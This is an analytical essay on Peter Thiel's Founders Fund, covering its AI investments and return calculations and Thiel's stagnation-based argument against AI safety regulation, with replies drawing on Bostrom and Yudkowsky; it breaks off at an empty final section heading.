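# Founders Fund: Peter Thiel's venture firm, its AI investments and its case against AI regulation

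## The firm and its AI investments

Founders Fund is a venture capital firm in San Francisco. It invests money from outside investors and its own staff in private companies, and profits if those companies later go public or are sold. Peter Thiel, Ken Howery and Luke Nosek, who had worked together at the payments company PayPal, started the firm in 2005. Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, joined them in 2006. The firm has owned shares in DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that built modern AI. Several of its partners argue publicly that stagnation and global regulation are worse dangers than AI.

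*No Rivals* (Gabriele, 2025) recounts that the firm's founders began with a promise never to remove entrepreneurs from their own companies. Many venture investors at the time expected to bring in professional managers once a company grew, and Gabriele describes the promise as a direct challenge to Michael Moritz of Sequoia Capital, a leading older firm. The firm also picks companies largely by their founders. Brian Singerman, a former partner, said in a June 2026 interview that more than 98% of his decisions rested on the strength of the founder (published in Chinese translation by 鲍 in *如果SpaceX失败，这个基金就不存在了*). He dismissed portfolio planning and ownership targets as nonsense, and aimed to put as much money as possible into the best companies at the best price he could get.

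The firm's largest holding fits this one partner's account. Founders Fund first put $20 million into SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, in 2008 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Founders Fund, Andreessen Horowitz, Valor, and the biggest VC winners*). It kept buying for almost two decades, investing about $600 million in all. When SpaceX listed in June 2026, the firm's stake of roughly 3% was worth more than $50 billion at the offer price (Dina, 2026, *Founders Fund's SpaceX stake is now worth over $50bn*). Singerman thinks the firm would not exist today if SpaceX had failed.

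The first fund held $50 million, of which Thiel supplied $38 million. Later funds reached $220 million in 2007, $625 million in 2011 and $1.3 billion in 2016. From 2020 the firm also raised growth funds, which buy into larger, later-stage companies. In March 2023, though, Thiel pushed the firm to halve its eighth early-stage fund, from about $1.8 billion to $900 million, against some resistance from colleagues. The third growth fund closed at $4.6 billion, according to *Founders Fund Closes $4.6 Billion Growth III Fund* (2025), a notice from the firm's lawyers, Cooley. The fourth, of $6 billion, followed in May 2026. Bloomberg's *Thiel’s Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026) reported that $4.5 billion came from outside investors and $1.5 billion, a quarter of the total, from Thiel, his senior colleagues and other employees.

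Nosek left in 2017, and Keith Rabois, another PayPal veteran, returned to the rival Khosla Ventures in 2024 after five years as a partner at Founders Fund. In July 2026 the firm hired Ryan Beiermeister, a former vice-president of product policy at OpenAI who had left in February after objecting to a planned feature that OpenAI later dropped, according to 中财网's *OpenAI前高管加盟Founders Fund 看好AI国防投资* (2026).

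By 2025 the firm had three directors, Thiel, Napoleon Ta and Trae Stephens, each with a veto over any deal above $10 million. Thiel could therefore block a purchase the size of the Anthropic one. The veto does not make his speeches the firm's policy, and he also invests and gives money away outside the firm. His $500,000 stake in Facebook was a personal investment. The Thiel Foundation, a charity, pays for the Thiel Fellowship, which began by giving young people $100,000 to leave college. Its alumni include Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Lucy Guo, a co-founder of Scale AI.

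### DeepMind

Thiel's route to DeepMind started with donations to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000. Thiel gave $100,000 in 2006 to match other people's gifts, and the Thiel Foundation's gifts eventually passed $1 million. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Its work was an early form of AI safety, which is research and policy meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control over them. Yudkowsky later concluded that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. People who expect catastrophe or extinction from AI are now called "doomers", a mostly hostile label.

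Thiel also backed the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman, both spoke there in 2010. They wanted to build AGI, which most academics then thought was a foolish aim for a company, and they needed an investor who did not mind that. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, knew that Thiel played, so he talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight instead of pitching DeepMind. Thiel invited the two men back the next day to hear about the company.

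The New York Times reported in 2023 that Thiel and Founders Fund invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time) in DeepMind, becoming its first major investor. Later backers included Musk, the Hong Kong firm Horizons Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also gave heavily to AI safety work.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Press reports put the price at between $400 million and $650 million. The sale clearly returned many times Founders Fund's original money, but the firm has not published what it received, so the exact multiple is unknown. Dividing the sale price by the first cheque would greatly overstate the return, because the cheque paid for only part of the company and later investors took shares of their own. Nosek opposed the sale. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, Nosek and Musk tried to raise money for a rival offer because Musk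 did not trust Google with the technology.

This episode is relevant to the later argument over regulation because Thiel found the most important AI laboratory of its decade through people who feared what such laboratories might build, and whose work he was then funding.

### OpenAI

Thiel is connected to OpenAI through Sam Altman, its chief executive. In 2012 Altman started an investment fund, Hydrazine Capital, with $21 million, much of it from Thiel. In 2015 Thiel became a part-time partner at the start-up programme Y Combinator while Altman was its president. When Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory that December, Thiel was one of the backers who together pledged $1 billion. Thiel did all of this separately from Founders Fund.

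In January 2023, within two months of the release of ChatGPT, Founders Fund agreed to buy OpenAI shares from existing holders at a valuation of $29 billion, The Information reported in *Some OpenAI Investors Sit Out Share Sale*. A valuation is the price of a whole company, calculated from what investors pay for part of it. If 1% of the shares costs $290 million, the valuation is $29 billion, whether or not anyone would pay that for all of them. The sellers kept the proceeds, so the deal gave OpenAI no money for research.

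Late in 2023, OpenAI arranged another sale of employees' and investors' shares, at a valuation of $86 billion. Founders Fund bought no more. The valuation had tripled in a year, and The Information reported wider unease among venture firms about high prices and about competition from Google and Amazon. Founders Fund's existing shares kept gaining value, but it missed the chance to buy more at that price. In 2025 it bought shares when OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $300 billion, about three and a half times the one it had turned down.

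### Anthropic and a worked return

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely out of concern for AI safety. Much of its early money came from people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The movement supplies a large share of the money and staff for AI safety. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried led the second. Thiel has since become a fierce critic of effective altruism.

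Founders Fund's first known investment in Anthropic came five years after the company started. Anthropic (2026) announced on 12 February that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The Singapore sovereign fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led the round, and Founders Fund was one of five co-leads. Shopifreaks' *Peter Thiel’s Founders Fund raises $6B for its largest-ever fund* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the firm invested $1.25 billion at a valuation of $350 billion. The valuations differ only because the higher one includes the $30 billion raised.

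Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. The basic offering raised $81 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*), and additional shares brought the total to $93.5 billion. The share price ended the first week at $88.91, which valued the company at $1.6 trillion, counting all options and similar claims as shares, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026).

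A first estimate of Founders Fund's return divides the later valuation by the entry valuation:

$1,600 billion ÷ $380 billion ≈ 4.2

The entry valuation has to include the new money. An investor who paid $1.25 billion in that round owned $1.25 billion ÷ $380 billion, or about 0.33%, of the company afterwards.

The true multiple is lower because of dilution. Whenever a company issues new shares, each old share becomes a smaller fraction of the whole, and part of the rise in valuation is simply the cash that newcomers have paid in. Anthropic did this twice after February. In May it raised $65 billion at $965 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported. If that valuation includes the new money, the May investors took 65 ÷ 965, or 6.7%, and everyone else kept 93.3% of their earlier fraction. In November the company sold 1.127 billion shares in the offering and about 313 million more, at the same price,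 to a group of chip and technology companies. A value of $1.6 trillion at $88.91 a share implies some 18 billion shares in total, so the November buyers held 8% and earlier owners kept 92%. Hence:

4.2 × 0.933 × 0.92 ≈ 3.6

On these figures, $1.25 billion had grown on paper to about $4.5 billion in nine months. Shares issued to staff over the same period would lower the multiple a little further. Fortune put the share price about 45% above the offer price on 4 December, which would raise the multiple to about 4.9.

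Even so, the firms that invested earlier did far better. At least four venture firms stood to make ten times their money or more, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*. Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners each held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock at the offer price, Dina reported. Founders Fund built its reputation on investing early in what others thought absurd, but it bought Anthropic stock late, alongside dozens of other institutions.

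### Smaller holdings

The firm's other AI-related investments range from an early laboratory that achieved little to data centres for the current AI boom. Its investments in Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and Polymarket, which runs a prediction market, are only loosely related to AI.

| Company | Founders Fund's role and date | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious (AI for robots) | Early backer, 2011; joined a $15 million round in 2012 | Not disclosed | Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought it in 2022 for about $100 million |
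| Scale AI (labelled training data) | Led a $100 million round, August 2019 | Just over $1 billion | Meta bought 49% in June 2025, at about $29 billion for the whole |
| Neuralink (brain implants) | Led a $280 million round, August 2023 | Not disclosed | Raised $650 million in June 2025, reportedly at about $9 billion |
| Polymarket (prediction market) | Led a $45 million round, May 2024 | Not disclosed | The owner of the New York Stock Exchange agreed in October 2025 to invest up to $2 billion, at about $8 billion |
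| Cognition (coding agents) | Led a $21 million round, March 2024, and larger ones after it | $2 billion in April 2024 | Valued at $10.2 billion in September 2025 |
| Crusoe (AI data centres) | Early investor; led a $600 million round, late 2024 | $2.8 billion | Valued at over $10 billion in October 2025 |

The valuations in the table overstate returns for the reason explained above. Scale AI still stands out because its valuation rose nearly thirtyfold in six years. Vicarious had the most ambitious aim of the six companies, human-like general intelligence, and sold for less than it had raised.

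### From caution to a few very large bets

In early 2024 Founders Fund was "largely" avoiding generative AI, which produces text, images and code, according to The Information, though it invested in Cognition within months. By the firm's annual meeting in September 2025, its policy had changed. The Information reported in *Founders Fund Shifts From Caution to Concentrated Bets on AI* that the firm was putting more money into its biggest AI positions, including OpenAI, Crusoe and General Matter, a nuclear fuel company it had started in-house. Thiel told the investors that scale would decide the AI race.

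Founders Fund's growth funds have made fewer and larger investments over time. The first put an average of $55 million into each of 31 companies, and the second put $225 million into each of 15. At the 2025 meeting, partners expected the third to put about $460 million into each of ten. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Stoke Brisk Pace of VC Fundraising* that it instead backed only seven, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Cognition and the payments company Ramp, at an average of about $600 million. That is about eleven times the first fund's average. The third fund put $1.25 billion into Anthropic and $1 billion into the weapons maker Anduril, which together made up almost half of its $4.6 billion.

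John Luttig, an investor at the firm, had already made an economic case that points the same way. In his 2024 essay *The Future of Foundation Models Is Closed-Source*, he argued that the rising cost of data and computing power would concentrate the market for large AI models in a few companies that keep their models to themselves. Free models depended on sponsors such as Meta, and he expected the sponsors to lose interest as costs grew. If he is right, most model developers will end up worth little, so an investor should pay a high price for one of the survivors rather than spread money across a dozen companies. But even four or five remaining companies could keep undercutting one another, and an investor who bought in at a $350 billion valuation expecting scarcity would then own part of a less profitable business than they had paid for. Luttig wrote for himself, and the firm has not said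 that his essay guided its purchases, though Thiel's remark about scale rests on much the same premise.

Founders Fund also has a reputation for not backing rivals. In 2025, a reporter at The Information contrasted it with venture firms that often back several companies in the same market. The contrast described a preference more than a rule, and it was roughly accurate until five months later, when the firm co-led Anthropic's round while holding shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor. In March 2026, the news digest Briefly relayed a TechCrunch report that counted Founders Fund among the few firms with significant stakes in both.

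The firm holds a stake in a third AI laboratory through SpaceX, which took over xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, in February 2026. Garfinkle calls SpaceX a "rocket and AI company", and TBPN Digest's *Anthropic closes $30B round at $350B valuation* (2026) counted three competing laboratories among Thiel's positions. The firm chose the other two as AI investments, but it bought into SpaceX as a rocket company and Musk added the laboratory later. By mid-November Thiel and his funds held 113 million fewer SpaceX shares than in June, a fall of 26.4%, according to Dobler (2026), in *Thiel hält 113 Millionen SpaceX-Aktien weniger*. Such a fall can come from sales or from a fund distributing shares to its own investors.

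The investments in OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to excuse, since the same growth fund deliberately bought both. A defender of the firm could answer that the usual objection to backing rivals concerns young companies, where an investor with a large stake and a board seat learns one founder's plans while advising another. An investor with a third of one percent of Anthropic has little influence there and probably sees little confidential information. That is a fair answer on the conflict of interest, but it means the firm can't claim to have picked a winner. Founders Fund has money in all three laboratories, so it gains if the leading AI companies as a group keep growing, and it depends much less than it once did on which founder does best.

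## The argument that stagnation is the greater danger

Founders Fund explained why it backs ambitious technology in a 2011 manifesto, *What happened to the future?*, long before it owned shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Bruce Gibney, then a partner, wrote the manifesto, and the firm promoted it with the complaint "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", a reference to Twitter's length limit at the time. The complaint expresses the stagnation thesis, the claim that progress outside computing has slowed sharply since about 1970. Thiel had argued for the thesis since about 2008, according to Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014). His foundation's Breakout Labs programme gave money to 19 futuristic start-ups in two years, partly to draw attention to the thesis.

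### The 2011 manifesto

Gibney began with the premise that technology is the main driver of growth in rich countries. Few economists would dispute that this is true over the long run. Techno-optimism is the stronger view that faster technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that slowing it usually does more harm than good.

Gibney then argued that most technologies outside computing had stopped improving quickly. Putting a kilogram into orbit cost about $19,000, hardly less than in the 1960s. Crossing the Atlantic was taking longer, for the first time since the Industrial Revolution. Drug companies were introducing fewer new medicines a year than they had averaged over the previous quarter-century. He thought the future people imagined in the 1960s had been hard to reach but possible, and had failed to arrive partly because nobody funded it as steadily as electronics.

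Broader statistics support him on the slowdown. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon estimated that total factor productivity in the United States, the output the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by about 0.6% a year from 1970 to 2014. Productivity doubles in 37 years at the earlier rate and in more than a century at the later one.

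Only some of Gibney's measures have improved since the manifesto. The list price of a launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket is roughly $3,000 a kilogram. US regulators approved 55 new drugs in 2023, up from 21 in 2010, but airline passengers cross the Atlantic no faster. The fall in launch costs is the best evidence for the manifesto, because a company in the firm's portfolio achieved it in an industry that had barely progressed for forty years.

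The argument about venture capital is weaker. Gibney observed that the average venture fund had lost money since 1999, and he blamed a move from difficult technology to trivial products, such as a website that sent messengers to offices with KitKats. He rejected the poor economy as an explanation because the best fifth of funds had kept doing well. But the best fifth of any group does well, and Gibney did not show that those funds had backed harder technology. The surge of investment in start-ups in the late 1990s could alone have lowered returns by raising the price of every company.

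From this he concluded that ambitious companies offer both better returns and more social value. He argued that popular investments are expensive, easy problems give a company no protection from imitators, and the best engineers prefer hard problems. Gibney acknowledged that the firm had "no direct evidence" that it should invest in clever people solving difficult technical problems, and wrote that it had to run the experiment. The firm's huge gain on SpaceX is a result of that experiment, but one such company isn't enough to tell whether the method was good or the firm was lucky.

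The manifesto's remarks on AI now look farsighted. Gibney called the field "relatively poorly funded" and thought powerful AI, even if it fell short of AGI, would probably be among the most important and lucrative advances in history. He gave no date for AGI and considered it less urgent than machines that could reproduce parts of human intelligence, such as speech and image recognition.

The New Yorker's *Flight of Fancy* called the manifesto underwhelming as an investment thesis but said readers had taken it as a kind of spiritual treatise. Founders Fund later made a podcast, *Anatomy of Next*, that presents the same outlook to a general audience. One season, *New World*, is about settling Mars.

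### Thiel's version

Thiel had reached some of these conclusions earlier through a more unusual argument. His 2008 Hoover Institution essay, *The Optimistic Thought Experiment*, is about how an investor should treat the possibility that the world economic and political order collapses. He called this a "secular apocalypse" and defined it as any future in which capitalism fails, whether through runaway technology or wars that end in fascism or anarchy. Nobody can profit from betting on it, because there would be nothing left to buy.

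His example is a share that will be worth $100 if globalization succeeds and nothing if it fails, with a one in ten chance of success. The usual calculation gives:

0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $0 = $10

Thiel suggested that an investor might reasonably pay far more, because money not spent on the share would be worthless after a collapse anyway. In every future where investors survive, the share is worth $100, so buying it for less would bring a profit.

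This argument works only if the company's success and a worldwide catastrophe are the only possible outcomes. Suppose that, of ten equally likely futures, one is a success, five are catastrophes, and in four the company fails while the rest of the world carries on. Money keeps its value in five of these futures, and the share is worth an average of $20 across those five, so an investor who paid $50 has made a bad bet. Most failed companies fail without a wider catastrophe. The argument also concerns only what an investor can gain, so it gives society no reason to neglect the catastrophe. Thiel did not claim that it did. He complained that financiers ignored the danger, and hoped that the right kind of globalization would prevent it, while warning that the wrong kind could end in worldwide tyranny.

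A year later, Thiel gave the argument a political purpose in *The Education of a Libertarian* (Cato Unbound, 2009). He wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. He thought voters would not choose free markets, and he blamed the growth of welfare and the extension of the vote to women, though he later added that no class of people should lose the vote. He therefore argued that libertarians should seek an escape from politics through technology, and named the internet, outer space and "seasteading", which means building new settlements at sea. He described a "deadly race between politics and technology" and wrote that technology would not win by itself.

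In the essay, the danger of stagnation goes well beyond slow growth. Someone who thinks new technology is the only way to escape coercive government will see a rule that delays it as blocking that escape, even if the rule prevents more harm than it causes. A reader who does not share Thiel's view of democracy has much less reason to see regulation that way.

In 2012 Thiel taught a class on start-ups at Stanford that included a session on AGI. Blake Masters, a student, published his notes, which are not a transcript, as *Notes Essays—Peter Thiel’s CS183* (2012). Thiel contrasted two views of machines that displace workers. The Luddites wanted to destroy the machines before that happened. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries gain from trade when each specializes in what it does relatively well, even if one is better at everything, and people and computers might divide work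 in the same way. Thiel doubted this would hold if an AI were 3,000 times better than people at everything, since humans do not trade with monkeys. He added that most technology keeps giving people more control over the world, whereas superhuman AI might take that control away altogether.

Ricardo's result technically holds even in this case, but it guarantees only some gain from trade. People could trade with such a machine and still earn too little to live on. Thiel's worry is therefore serious, and it is close to the worries of AI safety researchers.

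Thiel still thought AI a better opportunity than biotechnology. A new drug took ten years and $1.3 billion to develop, while anyone could work on AI in a basement without a regulator's permission. Few people were trying. One of his guests was a co-founder of Vicarious, the AI company backed by Founders Fund. In a forum discussion, *Peter Thiel's AGI discussion in his startups class @ Stanford*, readers noticed that Thiel was funding both Vicarious and the Singularity Institute's safety work. One called this inconsistent, while another thought it sensible for someone who did not yet know which mattered more.

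*Zero to One* (2014), the book that Thiel and Masters made from the class, is more reassuring. Its chapter on computers argues that they complement people rather than replace them, and its main example is PayPal. In 2000 the company was losing more than $10 million a month to credit card fraud. There were too many transactions for people to check, so PayPal's engineers wrote software to cancel the fraudulent ones automatically. The thieves changed their methods within hours. PayPal then had the software flag suspicious payments and left the final decision to human analysts, who adapted better. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and companies, on the same principle. He considered computers replacing people a worry for the twenty-second century.

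By June 2025, when Ross Douthat interviewed him for The New York Times, Thiel was emphasizing culture much more. Heer (2025) reported in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* Thiel's claim that progress stopped in 1969, when the Woodstock festival followed the moon landing by three weeks and "the hippies won". A writer in Commonweal interpreted Thiel as saying that AI and other breakthroughs were a last chance to escape stagnation, and that a globalist left might block them in the name of safety.

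Douthat also asked whether Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for a long time, said yes when Douthat asked again, and added that he wanted to "radically solve these problems", including death. Heer took the hesitation as a sign that rich technologists are sick of their own species, but a pause is poor evidence for that, especially when a yes follows. Thiel's answer shows that he wants humanity to change a great deal as well as to survive. People who want AI developed cautiously may have a different future in mind when they speak of survival.

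### Why progress slowed, and whether it did

Thiel mostly blames stagnation on fear. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he argued that unease about nuclear technology had spread to many other fields, including AI. He has often proposed a ticker-tape parade for the scientists who invented the mRNA vaccine, but thinks it would make people uncomfortable because the vaccine reminds them of risky virus research in Wuhan.

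Ideas may be getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with results in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) and found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This is a serious problem for Thiel's explanation, because chips are his own example of a field that kept progressing and that regulators left largely alone. If each advance takes more work even there, a similar slowdown in medicine or transport can be explained without the hippies Thiel blames. Fear and regulation could still have made the slowdown worse, and they are more plausible causes in nuclear power than in most industries.

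Heer accepts that growth slowed in the 1970s, and notes that left-wing historians have long said so. He objects to deregulation and lower taxes as the cure, because Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher introduced both and, by Thiel's own account, the stagnation continued. The objection has some force, but deregulation then mainly concerned finance, transport and telecommunications, while the approval of reactors and drugs stayed strict. It counts against tax cuts as a remedy more than against Thiel's complaint about particular technologies.

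Other critics doubt that there was much stagnation. Virginia Postrel, in *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future*, defends computers and the internet as real progress that met wants nobody had foreseen, and objects to treating them as dull beside the Hoover Dam. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) adds that small advances, combined in new ways, often build up into large ones. Both points are fair, but advances that large should eventually raise productivity, and Gordon's figures show only a modest and temporary rise around the turn of the century. Gibney had also noticed that computing's effect on productivity was hard to detect.

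The firm's own record is also awkward for this argument. Trusted Insight's *Founders Fund Manifesto* (2016) described the firm as best known for its early investment in Facebook, and the writer in Commonweal pointed out that investors like Thiel largely owe their fortunes to a deregulated internet. Gibney had already argued in 2011 that Facebook and Amazon counted as real technology because they had solved hard engineering problems. But almost any successful internet company meets that definition, so the contrast between flying cars and 140 characters loses most of its meaning. Gibney also advised looking for companies that are unpopular and difficult to assess, but Anthropic was neither when Founders Fund bought its shares.

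### AI as the test

Thiel now sees AI as the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation, according to *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of his views. If he is right, some sign of it should have appeared by the end of 2026.

AI has advanced research further in mathematics than in biology. It helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) covers the refutation of an assumption that many other results in computer science depended on. In biology, OpenAI's general-purpose models can now design new proteins, and about 11% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, UA.News reported in November. If ideas are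 getting harder to find, machines that do research cheaply are a plausible remedy, and these results are the best evidence so far that such machines are possible.

Company accounts show much less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. Any effects should appear early in software, because programmers adopted AI sooner than most workers. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

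Some of this gap is probably delay. McKinsey's survey came before the autumn's mathematical results, and firms take years to reorganize around a new tool. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. The software figures fit their explanation better than Thiel's, because ordinary apps need no regulator's approval, yet most of the extra code did not become extra products. Medicine may turn out differently, since a protein designed by AI faces the same slow and expensive trials that Gibney complained about in 2011. So far AI has sped up discovery in a few fields, but it has not ended the stagnation that Thiel and Gibney described in energy, transport, medicine and living standards.

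Thiel's forecast about timing has fared badly. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg of DeepMind now puts the chance of a minimal form of AGI before 2028 at over 50%. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published that month, even Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, which is sixty years before the twenty-second century begins.

The claim that computers complement people also no longer holds as a general rule. Bob McGrew of Palantir, another guest at the Stanford class, defended it by noting that decent chess players working with computers could beat computers playing alone. Today's chess programs gain almost nothing from human help. An Anthropic model found the core of a major new algorithm in October with no human input, according to the company's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). But people and computers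 do still work together. When another Anthropic model refuted two standard assumptions in computer science that month, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened its proof.

The doubts that Thiel raised in 2012 have held up better than the book's reassurance. Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, in which workers still have something to trade but the price they get for it can fall.

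## The argument against AI safety regulation, and the replies

Thiel bases his case against regulating AI on the stagnation thesis and a fear of world government. He presented it in four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in autumn 2025, then took the series to Paris in January 2026, Rome in March and Nashville in September and October. The Nashville organizers banned journalists, pens and notebooks, but the Nashville Scene had several recordings within an hour of the first lecture, according to Motycka's *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures*. Thiel gave the lectures in his own name, not the firm's.

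In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a false saviour who rules the world before it ends. Thiel thinks such a ruler would now promise "peace and safety", a phrase from the New Testament, and want to stop all science. In San Francisco he called Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). *EA as Antichrist* points out that the verse is usually taken to mean that people will feel secure just before disaster surprises them. On that interpretation, safety campaigners look more like the people giving the warning.

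### The argument without the theology

Thiel explained his reasoning most fully in an October 2024 interview, the Hoover Institution's *Part II*. He began with two novels from the early 1900s in which a charismatic politician takes over the world by giving hypnotic speeches. Thiel considers this a plot hole. He thinks the atomic bomb made such a takeover plausible, because once people could imagine a weapon that might kill everyone, a leader could win enormous power by promising to protect them from it.

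Next, Thiel argued that protection from AI would require control of the whole world. A country that banned dangerous research would still be at risk from research elsewhere, so someone would have to stop people everywhere from building the technology. He said this would mean having to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".

A government able to do that would have no rival and no territory outside its control. Thiel expects its taxes to be very high, because nobody could move away, and compared it to East Germany with no escape. He doesn't think leaving decisions to local government would help, since those about nuclear weapons or the climate would have to be made centrally.

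Finally, Thiel argues that such a government might last forever. He told his Nashville audience that "there is no precedent in human history" for a "global prison warden" giving up power willingly. McKay (2026), in *Peter Thiel*, quotes the remark from recordings that Politico obtained. Thiel concludes that world government, like human extinction, is a catastrophe to avoid. Joe Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with him, defends him in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* as someone using an old model to think about a new problem.

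In the Hoover interview, Thiel went further and said people should be "way more worried" about world government than about Armageddon, because no one is worried about it. That doesn't follow, because neglecting a danger gives people a reason to study it more but doesn't make it more likely or worse. Thiel's opponents also haven't ignored this danger. The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter on permanent totalitarianism in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited, warned that a world government would make such a regime much harder to remove.

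### What his opponents propose

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball is a technology that destroys civilization by default, and nobody can put it back. He imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Deterrence would fail there, because among billions of people a few would want to use one. He concluded that civilization would survive only with policing good enough to stop almost anyone in advance, and that dangers from states would require effective global governance. He also described a device that everyone would wear so that the authorities could watch them.

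Bostrom does describe the surveillance state that Thiel attacks, but he argues only that humanity would need it to survive if some possible technology would destroy civilization by default. He also discusses the danger that a despot would take over the system.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that any superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, and they propose an international treaty to prevent it. Inspectors would monitor every large collection of AI chips, perhaps anything above eight of the best chips of 2024. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training, and its members would have to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

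Monitoring chips is much less intrusive than monitoring keystrokes. A handful of factories make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. The trouble is that algorithms keep improving. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 arithmetic operations to train today would take this many in four years:

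10^26 ÷ 6^4 ≈ 7.7 × 10^22

A fixed limit on chips would therefore become easier to evade every year. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban the research for this reason, and policing research is closer to what Thiel fears than limiting chips is. The second step of his argument is most convincing against a total ban that has to last for decades.

### Limited treaties and irreversible outcomes

Most AI safety policy would require much less than a world government. Yuin Labs' *Termites* quotes the Jesuit Antonio Spadaro's complaint that Thiel treats any attempt to regulate AI as "a preparation for the reign of the Antichrist". The complaint is fair, because neither a national law that makes companies test their models nor a narrow treaty creates a world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants in countries it doesn't govern, and North Korea was able to leave the Non-Proliferation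 Treaty in 2003 and build a bomb.

North Korea also shows how such treaties fail. People who fear accidents and misuse can accept a treaty that works most of the time, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe a single failure could kill everyone. Thiel's claim that only an extreme authority could contain the danger becomes stronger as the danger becomes more extreme.

Thiel's own examples fit limited regulation better than he acknowledges. He has complained that the rest of the world defers to American regulators on drugs and nuclear reactors, so nobody could design a small reactor and build it in Argentina. This deference may well slow progress, but it came about without a world state, and Argentina is free to end it. In the Hoover interview, he also accepted trade treaties if people who don't believe in free trade negotiate them. The same condition would permit an AI treaty negotiated by people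 who distrust global regulators. Thiel has not said publicly why the condition shouldn't apply to AI, and according to Reason, he declined to offer any "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist.

Another reply is that extinction cannot be reversed, whereas every totalitarian state so far has eventually fallen or changed, and survivors rebuilt. Thiel's answer is that those states had outside rivals and a world government would have none. This is a good answer, but it shows at most that permanent tyranny is about as bad as extinction, and then the choice depends on probabilities. Suppose a treaty would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5% and raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 1% to 3%. The total chance of disaster would fall from 11% to 8%, and the treaty would be worth having. If the chance of tyranny rose to 8% instead, the total would be 13% and the treaty would be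 a mistake.

Thiel has given no such figures. He grants that AI has apocalyptic potential in the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, the first half of the same interview. But in 2025 he guessed that AI was roughly on the scale of the internet in the late 1990s, and he wasn't sure it could end the stagnation. If he is right, a treaty would prevent little harm, but it would also sacrifice little growth, because an AI that weak would not end the stagnation. The case for racing ahead depends on AI being very powerful, which also makes it harder to argue that AI is safe.

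### Whose interests the argument serves

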